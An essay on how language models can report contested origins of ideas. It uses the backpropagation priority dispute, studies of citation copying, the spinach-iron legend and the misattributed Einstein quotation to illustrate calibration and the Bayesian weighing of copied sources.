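# How language models should report contested attributions, dates and origins of ideas

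## What is being asked when someone asks who was first

A contested attribution is a claim about who originated something, or when, that informed sources disagree about. People now ask language models, the systems that power chatbots, about the contested origins of inventions, theorems, words and scientific methods. How a model should answer depends on the historical record and on what the person meant by "first", which the question usually doesn't specify.

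Backpropagation is the calculation by which nearly all modern neural networks learn, including language models. If someone asks who invented it, an accurate answer is that Seppo Linnainmaa described the calculation in a thesis in 1970, Paul Werbos developed it separately in the early 1970s, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986, and researchers still argue over the credit. The shorter answer, that Hinton invented it in 1986, is easy to remember but wrong, and Hinton himself has publicly rejected it. It is also an erasure, meaning that it presents one claimant as settled fact and names no documented rival. But the accurate answer gives five names to a student who wanted one for a timeline, and a model that treated every question of origins this way would obscure the plain answers that many of them have.

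A language model can reach either answer by two routes. The first is training, in which software adjusts the model's numerical parameters until the model predicts the next fragment of text well across an enormous body of writing. The trained model then generates the words that its parameters make likely, without looking anything up, so a name that appeared beside "invented backpropagation" on thousands of pages has a large advantage over a name in a Finnish thesis. The second route is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system fetches documents when the question is asked and adds their text to the model's input. The model then answers from both the documents and what it learned in training. Retrieval supplies evidence but does not settle which document to believe, and the documents can conflict because they differ in age or criterion or because one is mistaken.

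Historians sort documents by their distance from the event. A primary source is a record made by the person concerned or at the time of the event, such as a dated thesis, a letter or the original journal paper. A secondary source is a later account that relies on other records, as encyclopedias, news stories and most web pages do. Primary sources are usually better evidence, but they can be wrong. The online essay *backstory of backpropagation* quotes a 1995 interview in which Rumelhart recalled that his *Nature* paper on the method was "in the fall of '85". The printed paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), is marked as received on 1 May 1986 and published on 9 October 1986. Both records are primary, since Rumelhart was there, but the interview is a ten-year-old memory (he said "I think"), so the printed paper should take precedence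 on dates.

### Six ways to be first

Priority means being first by a stated criterion, and the word has no definite meaning without one. At least six criteria are in common use. A person may be the first to conceive an idea, write it down, publish it, make it work, name it or make it known.

Each sense of "first" calls for different evidence. Conceiving an idea leaves no trace, so the case for it normally rests on testimony, often the claimant's and often given decades later. Writing it down leaves a document, though perhaps only a single copy in a language few people read. Publication is the easiest to check, but it favours people who had access to journals. Who first made an idea work depends on what counts as working, because running a method once on a toy problem is a much lower bar than getting a result someone else wanted. The oldest use of a word may not show who named the idea, because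 words change their meaning. Showing who made an idea known requires evidence of whom other people read and what they started doing afterwards.

When one person does all six acts within a year, nobody needs to specify which one "first" refers to. They do need to when different people did them, because each person's supporters can truthfully say that person was first.

An idea can likewise have several dates, such as when someone first spoke of it, when it was written down, when copies circulated, when it was published and when it was first attested, which is the date of the oldest record anyone has found. If that record dates from year $T$, the idea originated in or before $T$, and later discoveries can only move that limit back. The record does not prove that its author originated the idea.

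A single claimant can have several dates, as Werbos does for backpropagation. *Backpropagation Through Time*, his 1990 article, gives 1972 as the year the Harvard faculty first heard the idea. The written version is his doctoral thesis, from 1974. *Backstory of backpropagation* reports that in the spring of 1975 Werbos lent a copy to Laveen Kanal, a pattern-recognition researcher, who later admitted that it had disappeared under the other papers on his desk. A 1978 journal article advertised the method as "dynamic feedback", but the appendix that explained it was cut because of page limits, and the essay dates effective publication to around 1982. (Werbos himself counts a manual for statistical software at MIT as the first publication, which would be several years earlier.) Wiley published the thesis as a book, *The roots of backpropagation*, in 1994. Citing "Werbos, 1994" is correct for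 the book but dates the idea about twenty years too late.

Some date conflicts are simple mistakes. A McKinsey page reports that some practitioners credit Linnainmaa with inventing backpropagation "already in the 1960s", although the thesis that supports his claim dates from 1970. Other conflicts are small but can still confuse a reader or a model. The 1986 *Nature* paper dates Frank Rosenblatt's book *Principles of Neurodynamics* to 1961 and the essay dates it to 1962, but both refer to the same book.

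### The calculation and its claimants

To judge who was first with backpropagation, a reader has to know what it does. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations governed by adjustable numbers called weights. Training requires knowing, for every weight, how much the network's final error would change if that weight changed slightly. The crude method is to change each weight in turn and rerun the network, which takes $n+1$ runs for $n$ weights. Backpropagation calculates the effect of every weight with one forward run and one backward pass through the network.

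Werbos gives a miniature example with two equations, $z_2 = 4z_1$ and $z_3 = 3z_1 + 5z_2$. The direct effect of $z_1$ on $z_3$ is 3. But $z_1$ also acts through $z_2$, so its total effect is $3 + 5 \times 4 = 23$. The backward pass finds this by starting at the end: $z_3$ has an effect of 1 on itself, $z_2$ therefore gets 5, and $z_1$ gets 5 times 4 plus its direct 3. For any number of steps the rule is

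$$\bar{u}_j = \sum_i \bar{u}_i \, d_{ij}$$

where $\bar{u}_j$ is the total effect of quantity $j$ on the final result, $d_{ij}$ is the direct effect of $j$ on $i$, and the sum runs over every quantity $i$ that uses $j$. Mathematicians call this the reverse mode of differentiation. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, shows that for a single final result its cost is a small fixed multiple of the cost of the original calculation, however many inputs there are.

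That formula contains nothing about neural networks, and much of the dispute starts there. The question "Who invented it?" doesn't specify what counts as inventing or what "it" is. The chain rule of calculus, on which everything here relies, goes back to a manuscript Leibniz wrote in 1676. The backward sum is one way of organising the chain rule. Using it to adjust a network's weights is an application, and showing that a network trained this way learns useful features by itself is a further result. A different person can be first for each of these.

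Linnainmaa wanted to know how rounding errors build up in a long computation. Each step introduces a small error, and the effect of that error on the final answer is exactly $\bar{u}_j$. Griewank reports Linnainmaa's recollection that he thought of the method one afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970. He put it in his master's thesis that year and published some of the results in English only in 1976. He did not promote it as an efficient way to compute gradients (the full set of such effects, which training needs), and it got little response until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s.

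Werbos told an interviewer in 1993 that he came to backpropagation while trying to turn Freud's notion of psychic energy into equations. In the same interview, which *backstory of backpropagation* quotes at length, he said a Harvard committee first doubted the method would work and later judged it too trivial for a doctorate. He graduated by applying it to a political scientist's model of nationalism, and he calls that 1974 forecast the method's first practical application.

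Rumelhart rediscovered the method in 1982 by extending a known rule for training single-layer networks. The 1986 paper with Hinton and Williams introduces back-propagation as "a new learning procedure". Its four references include neither Linnainmaa nor Werbos, though the text credits David Parker and Yann Le Cun with discovering variants independently. The paper also reports experiments of a kind the earlier claimants had not set out to do. One network learned to detect mirror symmetry after 1,425 sweeps through 64 patterns, using just two intermediate units. Another learned relationships in two family trees from 100 of the 104 possible facts and got the remaining four right. Its intermediate units encoded each person's generation and branch of the family, information its inputs did not include.

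### What the later dispute was about

In 2019 Hinton received the Honda Prize, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural-network researcher in Switzerland, published a critique of the citation. Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020) reported their exchange. Schmidhuber objected that Honda had credited Hinton with other people's inventions, including backpropagation. Hinton replied, "I have never claimed that I invented backpropagation," and added that Rumelhart had invented it independently, long after people in other fields. He did claim to have shown clearly that it could learn interesting internal representations, which in his view made it popular.

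The two men agree on the history. Schmidhuber holds that an inventor should get credit for inventing and a populariser for popularising, and in his reply Hinton places himself among the popularisers. This part of the argument disappears once someone states which kind of credit is meant. The disagreement about the name disappears in the same way. Synced credits the 1986 paper with the term, while *backstory of backpropagation* credits Rosenblatt, who wrote of a "back-propagating error-correction procedure" in the early 1960s. His procedure was a set of rough rules for passing error signals to a hidden layer and didn't use gradients. Rosenblatt used the phrase first, and the 1986 paper applied it to the present algorithm.

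Other disagreements remain even after the criterion for being first is stated. Griewank writes that Gerardi Ostrowski discovered and used the reverse mode "some five years earlier" than Linnainmaa, for models of chemical processes, although the publication he cites is from 1971. Schmidhuber's chronology, *Who invented backpropagation?*, lists that publication only as "closely related work" and credits Linnainmaa with the first explicit description. Both are talking about the same calculation, so someone has to read the 1971 paper and look for evidence of what Ostrowski was doing around 1965.

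The sources also disagree about how much of the application to neural networks was already in Werbos's thesis. Werbos's patent *Neural networks for intelligent control* describes the thesis as the place where backpropagation solved the problem of training multilayer networks. Schmidhuber's chronology describes only "some preliminary, NN-specific discussion" in a single subsection. Werbos has an interest in the matter, and Schmidhuber has spent years arguing about credit in this field, so neither description should substitute for the text of the thesis. Because the thesis is in print, this is one of the easier disputes to narrow.

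Someone who asks who was first may also be asking who deserves the honour, which no document can settle. After Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Stephen Grossberg, another pioneer of neural networks, protested in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes* that many people had developed backpropagation before Hinton, among them Shun'ichi Amari in 1967, Werbos in 1974 and Parker in 1982. Rumelhart was willing to believe that Amari had found the method in the late 1960s, but said that Amari "didn't do anything with it". Whether that matters depends on what a prize is for. Hinton has conceded that the early papers failed to cite previous inventors because he and his co-authors did not know the history. Schmidhuber holds that a re-inventor who learns of earlier work must say so afterwards. People who accept all these dates can still disagree about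 whether Hinton has met that standard.

| Criterion | Best-supported answer | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Conceived the calculation | Ostrowski, about 1965, or Linnainmaa, 1970 | Both dates come from a later account; Amari and the control theorists of the 1960s have claims to the same idea or close relatives |
| Wrote it down | Linnainmaa, 1970 | Whether an older document contains the full method |
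| Published it | Ostrowski and co-authors, 1971, or Linnainmaa, 1976 | How complete the 1971 paper is; whether a thesis counts as publication |
| Made it work | Linnainmaa for the bare calculation, 1970; Werbos for a practical forecast, 1974; Rumelhart and colleagues for learned internal features, 1986 | What counts as working, and whether Ostrowski's earlier use has documents behind it |
| Named it | Rosenblatt for the phrase, early 1960s; Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams for its present sense, 1986 | Very little |
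| Made it known | Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986 | Almost nothing; Werbos himself calls their work pivotal |

*Backstory of backpropagation* reduces all this to a contrast between priority and "paternity", meaning descendants in later research. It credits Linnainmaa with priority only, Rumelhart with paternity only, and Werbos with both, which is why it favours Werbos as originator. That opinion is defensible, but it gives priority to both Linnainmaa, for work dated 1970, and Werbos, for work dated 1971. This makes sense only if Linnainmaa was first with the calculation and Werbos was first to propose it as a method for training networks, which the essay does not quite say.

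### Multiple discovery and the names of things

Discoveries are often made more than once, as backpropagation was. Besides Ostrowski, Linnainmaa and Werbos, Griewank lists people who arrived at the reverse mode from circuit design, compiler optimisation and the theory of rational functions, and he adds himself, in the summer of 1987. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought this was normal in science. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), he hypothesised that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need special explanation. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes this passage and gives his example of Henry Cavendish, who left unpublished many findings that others later made independently. Merton (1963) added that the existence of multiple discoveries had itself been pointed out repeatedly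 over a century and a half, by scientists, historians, lawyers, Marxists and anti-Marxists.

The words "in principle" make the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can always say that a lone discoverer got there before the others had time. It is still a useful rough guide to how often rivals exist. A model that recalls a single name for a major scientific idea should give some weight to the possibility that there were others, but it should report a dispute only if someone has documented a rival.

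Names are also a poor guide to who was first. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed that "no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer", and called this Stigler's law of eponymy. LITFL's *Stigler's Law of Eponymy* recounts that he credited the idea to Merton so that the law would be an example of itself, which he called an attempt "to frame the self-proving theorem". Taken literally, the law is a joke, since one well-named theorem would refute it. Its serious point is that a person's name on a discovery shows whom later people associated with it, which is evidence of who made it known but only weak evidence of who conceived it. The criteria fully answer the question of who first stated Stigler's law. Stigler was first with the wording and the name, and Merton was first with the idea, by Stigler's own account.

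### Confidence about the answer and confidence about the dispute

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence are true. Of all the claims a model makes at 80% confidence, about 80% should turn out right:

$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{stated confidence} = p) = p$$

When an attribution is contested, a model can be more or less confident in two separate claims. One is that a given person was first by a given criterion, and the other is that informed people disagree about this. A model can have good grounds for 95% confidence that the matter is in dispute while giving no claimant more than 50%. Calibration is therefore not just a matter of more hedging, meaning wording such as "probably" or "historians disagree" that marks a claim as uncertain or disputed.

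Backpropagation shows that a model's confidence in an answer is separate from its confidence about whether informed sources disagree. On who conceived the backward calculation, a model should be nearly certain that informed sources differ and should spread its confidence over several names. It should be confident that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made the method widely known in 1986, and equally confident that hardly any informed people dispute this, so it can name them without discussing other candidates. A model may also be ignorant of something nobody disputes. Werbos said that he built the method into a command in MIT's statistical software, but a model asked for the month probably cannot supply it. It should say that it does not know rather than call the month "disputed", which would invent a controversy.

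Conflicting web pages don't establish a dispute either. Many press articles have named Hinton as the inventor of backpropagation, which Hinton has called "completely wrong". A model that counted pages would find a lot of disagreement, but the two people who argued about it most publicly agree that Hinton didn't invent it. The estimate should reflect disagreement among people who know the record.

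An unstated criterion lowers confidence in a way that is easily mistaken for ignorance. The chance that a single name is the right reply is

$$P(\text{name is right}) = \sum_c P(\text{asker means } c) \times P(\text{name was first by } c)$$

where $c$ runs over the criteria. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model gives Linnainmaa 85% for writing the calculation down first and almost nothing for making it known, and that askers are evenly split between those two meanings. The bare reply "Linnainmaa" is then right a little over 42% of the time, although the model's grasp of the history is quite good. Adding "possibly" would report the low number honestly and leave the asker no wiser. Writing "Linnainmaa was the first known to have written it down, in 1970" brings the figure back to 85%.

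The two kinds of confidence also differ in how people can check them. A careful reader can usually find out from the existing literature whether informed people disagree. But the evidence for whether Ostrowski had the reverse mode in 1965 may have been in papers that no longer exist. Someone testing models on disputed inventions can therefore often grade what the models report about the dispute, but not the name they favour.

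## How wrong attributions spread, and why ten sources can count as one

A model that finds ten web pages naming the same inventor may have only one piece of evidence. Most people who write about who was first get their answer from someone else's page, and a whole group of pages often traces back to a single newspaper story, review article or offhand remark. That original record or report is the group's evidence root. Sources with the same root are not independent, because a mistake in the root reaches all of them.

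How much evidence ten pages provide therefore depends on how they came to agree. Researchers have studied this mostly in scientific journals, where authors must list their sources and readers can check them. Ordinary web pages face fewer checks, so error rates from journals probably understate the problem for a model that learns from the web and searches it.

### Copying a reference without reading the work

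In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury used misprints in reference lists to estimate what share of scientists read the papers they cite. A 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had collected 4,300 citations, 196 of which contained a misprint. There were only 45 distinct misprints among them, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people who each take a reference from the original paper are unlikely to mistype it in exactly the same way, so a repeated misprint suggests that the later author copied the reference from another author's list.

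If $T$ is the number of misprinted citations and $D$ the number of distinct misprints, then at least $T - D$ authors copied, which here is 151. Giving the other 45 the benefit of the doubt, the share who consulted the original is

$$R \approx \frac{D}{T} = \frac{45}{196} \approx 0.23$$

Some of those 45 may have been copying too, and made a fresh mistake while doing it. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore modelled the process. Each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites the original. With probability $R$ the author consults the original, and otherwise copies the reference as it stands. Either way a new misprint can creep in. For $N$ citations in total, the model gives

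$$R = \frac{D}{T} \times \frac{N - T}{N - D} \approx 0.22$$

This estimate assumes that the share of misprints has become constant. Without that assumption, it falls to 0.17. The paper's headline figure is about 20%.

The 20% figure is rougher than it looks. Simkin and Roychowdhury put the chance of an accidental repeat at 1 in 10,000, which is too low, since a four-digit page number can have one wrong digit in only 36 ways. Even so, chance would spread the misprints across those possibilities rather than produce the same one 78 times. A bigger problem is that someone can copy a reference from a list and still have read the paper. Simkin and Roychowdhury consider this rare because anyone with the original at hand could just as easily type the reference from it. That seems optimistic about how people compile bibliographies. On the other hand, they count anyone who checked the reference in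 a reliable database as a "reader", so the 20% includes people who never opened the paper.

*An introduction to the theory of citing* also acknowledges that misprinted citations are not a representative sample, because fewer of them come from people who consulted the original. The estimate also varies from paper to paper. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, a follow-up on twelve well-known papers, includes one with 419 citations for which the different methods give estimates between 0.29 and 0.40.

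An older study by Broadus (1983) suggests a lower rate of copying. In a book, the biologist Edward O. Wilson got one word wrong in the title of an article by W. D. Hamilton. Of the 148 later papers that cited both the book and the article, 23% repeated the wrong title. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, an online catalogue of scholarly legends that describes the study, also calls the 80% non-reading rate too high, but concedes that errors turn up so often that the figure is hard to dispute. The two figures measure different things, because Broadus counted only papers that repeated one mistake, and many of the others could have copied a correct reference from elsewhere. Copying is evidently common, but the evidence doesn't establish 80% as a general rate.

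### Claims that outgrow their sources

A correct reference can still lead to a paper that doesn't support the claim. Medical researchers call this a quotation error, where "quotation" means any statement with a reference, not only words in quotation marks. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) combined 46 studies that compared a total of 32,074 such statements with their sources. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). About half of these (8.0% of all quotations) were major errors, in which the source did not support the claim at all. Minor errors include writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

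Error rates vary widely around the average. The prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would be expected to fall, runs from 5% to 46%. The rate also depends on whether errors are divided by the number of references or the number of quotations. An earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), found a total error rate of 25.4%. Many studies had counted references rather than quotations, although a paper may cite the same reference several times, so the 2025 review estimated the missing number of quotations. Applying that correction to the 2015 studies lowers their rate to 17.0%, and Baethge and Jergas found no improvement since the 1980s.

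Medicine is probably not unusual. *MyCites*, a proposal for marking inaccurate citations, reports a check of 306 citations in ecology. It found that 7.2% of the cited articles did not support the claim at all, which is close to the medical figure for major errors.

Some of these mistakes arise independently, when two authors misread the same paper, and others are copied from one paper to the next. Pavlovic and colleagues (2020), summarised in *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis*, attributed a fifth of the inaccurate citations they found to chains in which authors seemed to have copied the error from earlier papers. Baethge and Jergas separately count secondary quotations, in which an author cites a review for a finding that belongs to another paper. These made up 5.3% of quotations in the 18 studies that looked for them. They give the reviewer credit for other people's work, and the next author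 may never learn whose it was.

When a claim changes as it spreads, it usually loses a qualification. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, they had found only four reasonably well documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. The letter did not cover people taking opioids at home for months. When Pamela Leung and colleagues traced its later use in 2017, they found 608 citations. Of these, 439 (72%) used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. Language models sometimes invent references, but Porter and Jick did write this letter, and nearly all of those citations would have passed a check of names and page numbers.

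Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced this kind of growth through a whole literature. He collected all 242 English-language papers in the medical database PubMed that discussed one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, and that it damages them. He classified each of the 675 citations he found as supportive, neutral or critical.

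Ten of the important papers contained experimental data on the claim. Four supported it and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten. All four came from one laboratory, and two of them probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. Two of the six neglected papers came from that same laboratory, so the bias seems to have been against the results rather than the researchers.

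Review articles then multiplied the imbalance. Greenberg counted the citation paths a reader could follow from paper to paper. Of these, 95% ran through four reviews by one research group, none of which contained new data on the claim. One experimental paper had found no β amyloid in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirming the claim. Over ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 supportive paths.

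A related claim about timing began as a guess and was later cited as fact. One paper had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. A later paper cited it as support for stating, without qualification, that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations supporting the claim, nine were to papers that contained nothing about timing.

Greenberg did most of the classifying himself, a colleague checked 17% of it, and he picked a claim he had reason to find interesting. One network isn't enough to show how common the pattern is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a similar case, in which surgeons examined citations among 51 follow-up studies of a lung operation. They found that believers in the operation cited each other heavily, while an article that questioned its effectiveness had only two citations.

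Some claims can't be traced to an original source. According to the response to peer reviews of *Representing Physician Suicide Claims as Nanopublications*, researchers who traced statements about how many doctors die by suicide could identify no single primary source. Every chain of citations ended in a claim without a reference, a paper that did not seem to make the claim, or a document they could not get.

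### Spinach, iron and the missing decimal point

The Norwegian researcher Ole Bjørn Rekdal came across a story about spinach in a 1995 medical article by K. Sune Larsson on how false data spread through inadequate citation. Larsson wrote that spinach had an undeserved reputation for iron because someone had misplaced a decimal point, which made its iron content look ten times too high. Larsson cited a 1981 article in the *British Medical Journal* by Terence Hamblin, a cancer researcher.

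In *Shades of grey in academic citation practice* (2016), an essay for the Norwegian National Research Ethics Committees, Rekdal considers how he could cite the story when passing it on. He could cite Larsson alone, but that would give Larsson credit for Hamblin's discovery. He could write "Hamblin, cited in Larsson", which is honest but lazy when Hamblin's article is a few clicks away. He could cite Hamblin without reading him, and almost certainly nobody would notice. He could also make the claim look very solid by adding recent books and articles from respectable publishers, although they all led back to the same sentence in Hamblin.

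He read Hamblin's 1981 article instead. It gives no reference for the decimal error and doesn't name the person who made it or whoever corrected it. Larsson had also mixed up the dates, writing that the myth began in the 1930s, when Hamblin had written that German chemists corrected the mistake in that decade.

Mike Sutton, a British criminologist, had traced the decimal story to Hamblin earlier. *Spinach, Iron and Popeye* (2010) recounts how he told it to an audience in Manchester as a lesson in the dangers of bad data, using a BBC web page as his source. The next day he began looking for the original, but after weeks of searching, every lead still led back to Hamblin. Sutton wrote to Hamblin, who replied that he could not remember where he had got the story but was sure he had not made it up. He thought it might have come from *Reader's Digest*. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* notes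 that Rekdal did find the story there, but in an issue published eight years after Hamblin's article.

Sutton concluded that Hamblin had invented the decimal error. This was wrong as well, and Sutton later found two earlier versions by Arnold Bender, a British professor of nutrition. With those in hand, it is possible to watch the claim harden:

| Year | Writer | What happened to the decimal point |
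|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Bender, in a lecture | Spinach's fame "may well have grown from a misplaced decimal point" |
| 1977 | Bender, in a letter to *The Spectator* | The fame "appears to have been based on a misplaced decimal point" |
| 1981 | Hamblin | Chemists had shown that earlier workers "had put the decimal point in the wrong place" |
| 1995 | Larsson | The myth "was due to misleading information in the original publication" |

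Nobody produced new evidence between 1972 and 1995. The guess became a finding because each writer stated it a little more firmly than the last, although nobody has proven that Hamblin had read Bender. The guess also predates Bender's 1972 lecture, since he credited a Dutch colleague, Professor den Hartog, with tracing the possible origin.

In *The wrong old narrative*, a post on the blog *Histories of Ecology*, Joachim Dagg offers an explanation for the mix-up. He found no misplaced decimal point in the nineteenth-century figures for spinach, but he did find one in a 1939 article in *Science* about the iron in butter beans. A journal printed a correction directly after a note on spinach's oxalic acid, which stops the body from absorbing iron. Dagg suggests that Bender or den Hartog merged the two items in memory. The reconstruction is ingenious, but he has no document showing that either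 man saw that page.

Fresh spinach is mostly water, so a source can exaggerate its iron content tenfold without a misprint. *Dietetic Notes* (1908), a short medical item, lists 40 milligrams of iron per 100 grams of dried spinach and warns readers to allow for the water. Fresh spinach has about 4 milligrams. Anyone who copied the first number without the word "dried" would have made the same tenfold error as the supposed misplaced decimal point. Mielewczik and Moll (2016), in *Spinach in Blunderland*, include this mix-up among the three common versions of the legend. Sutton instead favors faulty measurement that contaminated the samples, and the question is still open.

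Mielewczik and Moll established that spinach's reputation for iron is older than the sources usually blamed for it. In 1846 a chemist named Saalmüller published an analysis of the iron in spinach, and in 1852 an anonymous encyclopaedia entry called spinach rich in iron. Most versions of the legend blame a German table from about 1870 or a Swiss study from the 1890s, both too late to have started the belief.

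### When a copy becomes the source

Sutton also found that Wikipedia's 2009 entry on Popeye attributed his eating spinach to an 1870 study with a misprint. The entry's only reference was the BBC page that had misled Sutton, and that page had no references. A reader comparing the two would have seen an encyclopaedia and a broadcaster agree. Both were also wrong about Popeye, because his creator, E. C. Segar, had him recommend spinach for its vitamin A.

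Circular reporting goes one step further. Someone adds an unsourced statement to Wikipedia, a journalist repeats it, and an editor then cites the journalist's article as the source, so the statement is supported by a copy of itself. Eric Randall described an example in the *New Yorker* in 2014. In 2008 a student named Dylan Breves, as a private joke, added to Wikipedia that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, is "also known as" the Brazilian aardvark. Newspapers and a university press book picked up the name, and the Wikipedia entry eventually cited a 2010 newspaper article as evidence for it. By then some people really were calling the animal that. Breves is still the correct answer to who named it, even though a false answer has a better reference.

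Circular sourcing is hard to see from the finished pages. The dates usually reveal it, because the Wikipedia edit is older than every article cited to support it. A model that reads only the current text of an entry doesn't get those dates, though Wikipedia keeps the full history of each page.

### How a saying reached Einstein

Sayings have their own kind of misattribution, in which the wording barely changes but the credit moves to someone better known. *Leprechaun Hunting & Citogenesis* gives an example. A popular quotation advises people to be interested in "a thousand other things well", and readers often credit it to Horace Walpole, who died in 1797. It was written by the lesser-known Hugh Walpole, a twentieth-century novelist, whose wording was "a thousand other things as well". Leaving out "as" changed the advice from a plea for curiosity to an impossible demand.

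People usually credit Albert Einstein with a much more popular line, "Insanity is doing the same thing over and over again and expecting different results." Quote Investigator (2017), a website that traces sayings to dated documents, found no substantive evidence that he said or wrote it. *The Ultimate Quotable Einstein*, the standard reference on his sayings, lists it as misattributed.

The oldest close match appeared on 11 October 1981 in a Knoxville, Tennessee, newspaper's report on a meeting of Al-Anon, a support group for the families of alcoholics. The report quoted the line from an unnamed woman. In November 1981 a pamphlet from Narcotics Anonymous, a related fellowship for drug users, included the sentence "Insanity is repeating the same mistakes and expecting different results." Rita Mae Brown attributed the saying to a character called Jane Fulton in her 1983 novel *Sudden Death*.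 The actor John Larroquette gave an interviewer his own version in January 1986, without crediting anyone.

The first known attribution of the saying to Einstein appeared on 19 November 1990, when a newspaper in Austin, Texas, quoted a district attorney, Ronnie Earle, as saying that "Einstein once said" it. This was 35 years after Einstein's death in 1955 and nine years after the saying had appeared in print without his name. By the following summer, an Indiana judge was also attributing it to Einstein. There is no sign that Earle made the connection himself. He may have heard it from somebody, in which case the first attribution is older and perhaps lost.

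The earliest known date has also moved. In 2013 the language blog Grammarphobia discussed Brown's novel alongside hints that the line had circulated earlier in the recovery movement. Quote Investigator's 2017 article began with the November 1981 pamphlet. On 30 July 2019 Bill Mullins announced the Knoxville clipping in *Insanity is doing the same thing over and over, expecting different results* (2019), a post to a mailing list for linguists, and Quote Investigator added it the next day. A model trained on text up to early 2019 would give November 1981, which was the earliest date known at the time but is a month later than the current one.

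Careful research gets copied too. *Insanity Is Doing the Same Thing Over and Over Again* (2022), a blog page, repeats Quote Investigator's article with many words swapped for near-synonyms, presumably to disguise the copying. Al-Anon has become "Al-Betimes" and Rita Mae Brown is "Rita Mae Brownish". Like Simkin and Roychowdhury's page numbers, the mangled names identify the page as a copy. A cleaner paraphrase would look like a second, independent investigation with the same conclusion, but it would add no evidence, even if that conclusion were correct.

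### What ten agreeing pages are worth

Bayes' rule gives a way to count them. Let $H$ be the claim that a certain person was first, and let $E_1, \dots, E_n$ be the pages that name this person. The odds on $H$ are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. If the pages are independent, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)}{P(\neg H \mid E_1, \dots, E_n)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(E_i \mid H)}{P(E_i \mid \neg H)}$$

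The odds that the claim is true, after reading the pages, are the prior odds times one likelihood ratio for each page. Each ratio is the probability that the page would name this person if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would do so if the claim were false.

Suppose a writer who researches the question independently names the person usually credited with probability 0.6 if the attribution is true and 0.2 if it is false. Each independent page naming that person then triples the odds that the attribution is true. Starting from even odds, ten such pages raise the odds to $3^{10}$, or 59,049 to 1, which makes the attribution almost certain.

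Now suppose that nine of the ten writers copied the tenth. Once the first page exists, a pure copy will name the same person whether the claim is true or false, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. The nine copies therefore leave the odds at 3 to 1, the same as from a single page.

Real pages fall somewhere in between. Say each later writer copies an existing page with probability $c$ and otherwise does independent research. The ratio for each later page is then

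$$\frac{c + (1 - c) \times 0.6}{c + (1 - c) \times 0.2}$$

With $c = 0.9$ this is 0.96/0.92, or about 1.043. Nine such pages multiply the odds by about 1.47, bringing them to roughly 4.4 to 1.

| Chance that each later writer copies | Ratio for each later page | Odds from all ten pages | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | about 40 to 1 | 98% |
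| 0.8 | 1.095 | about 6.8 to 1 | 87% |
| 0.9 | 1.043 | about 4.4 to 1 | 81% |
| 1 | 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |

The inputs are invented, but the odds drop steeply for any reasonable choice. Even a copying rate of one half makes the odds more than 99.9% lower than they would be with ten independent pages.

In practice nobody knows the copying rate, and a small doubt about independence is expensive. Suppose a model is 99% sure that ten pages are fully independent and allows a 1% chance that nine are copies. The combined odds are

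$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.6^{10} + 0.01 \times 0.6}{0.99 \times 0.2^{10} + 0.01 \times 0.2} \approx 6$$

or 6 to 1, nowhere near 59,049. The reason is that ten independent writers who each get the name right 60% of the time would all agree only about 0.6% of the time, while copies always agree. On a difficult question, perfect agreement is itself a sign of copying. (On an easy one, where independent writers hardly ever go wrong, it's much less suspicious.)

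A copy has a ratio of exactly 1 only if its writer would have repeated the claim whether or not it was true. A writer who checks the root, finds it sound and then repeats the claim adds evidence, because they would have stopped if the root hadn't supported it. Rekdal started from Larsson, but he would still have been a valuable tenth source on spinach if he had repeated the claim after checking it. A list of links doesn't show which writers checked, and search assistants that cite several pages with one evidence root present them as though every writer did.

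### One earlier record against ten pages

A single dated document can outweigh the lot. Take the claim that nobody had written down the backpropagation calculation before 1986, and suppose that ten web pages support it at the 4.4 to 1 worked out for mostly copied pages. Against them stands Linnainmaa's thesis, dated 1970. If the claim were true, a thesis containing the calculation could have that date only through a forgery, a cataloguing mistake or a misreading. Call the chance of that 1 in 1,000. If the claim is false, somebody would have had a fair chance of finding such a document by now, say one half. The likelihood ratio is 0.001/0.5, or 1 to 500, and the odds become

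$$4.4 \times \frac{1}{500} \approx 0.009$$

which is about 114 to 1 against the claim.

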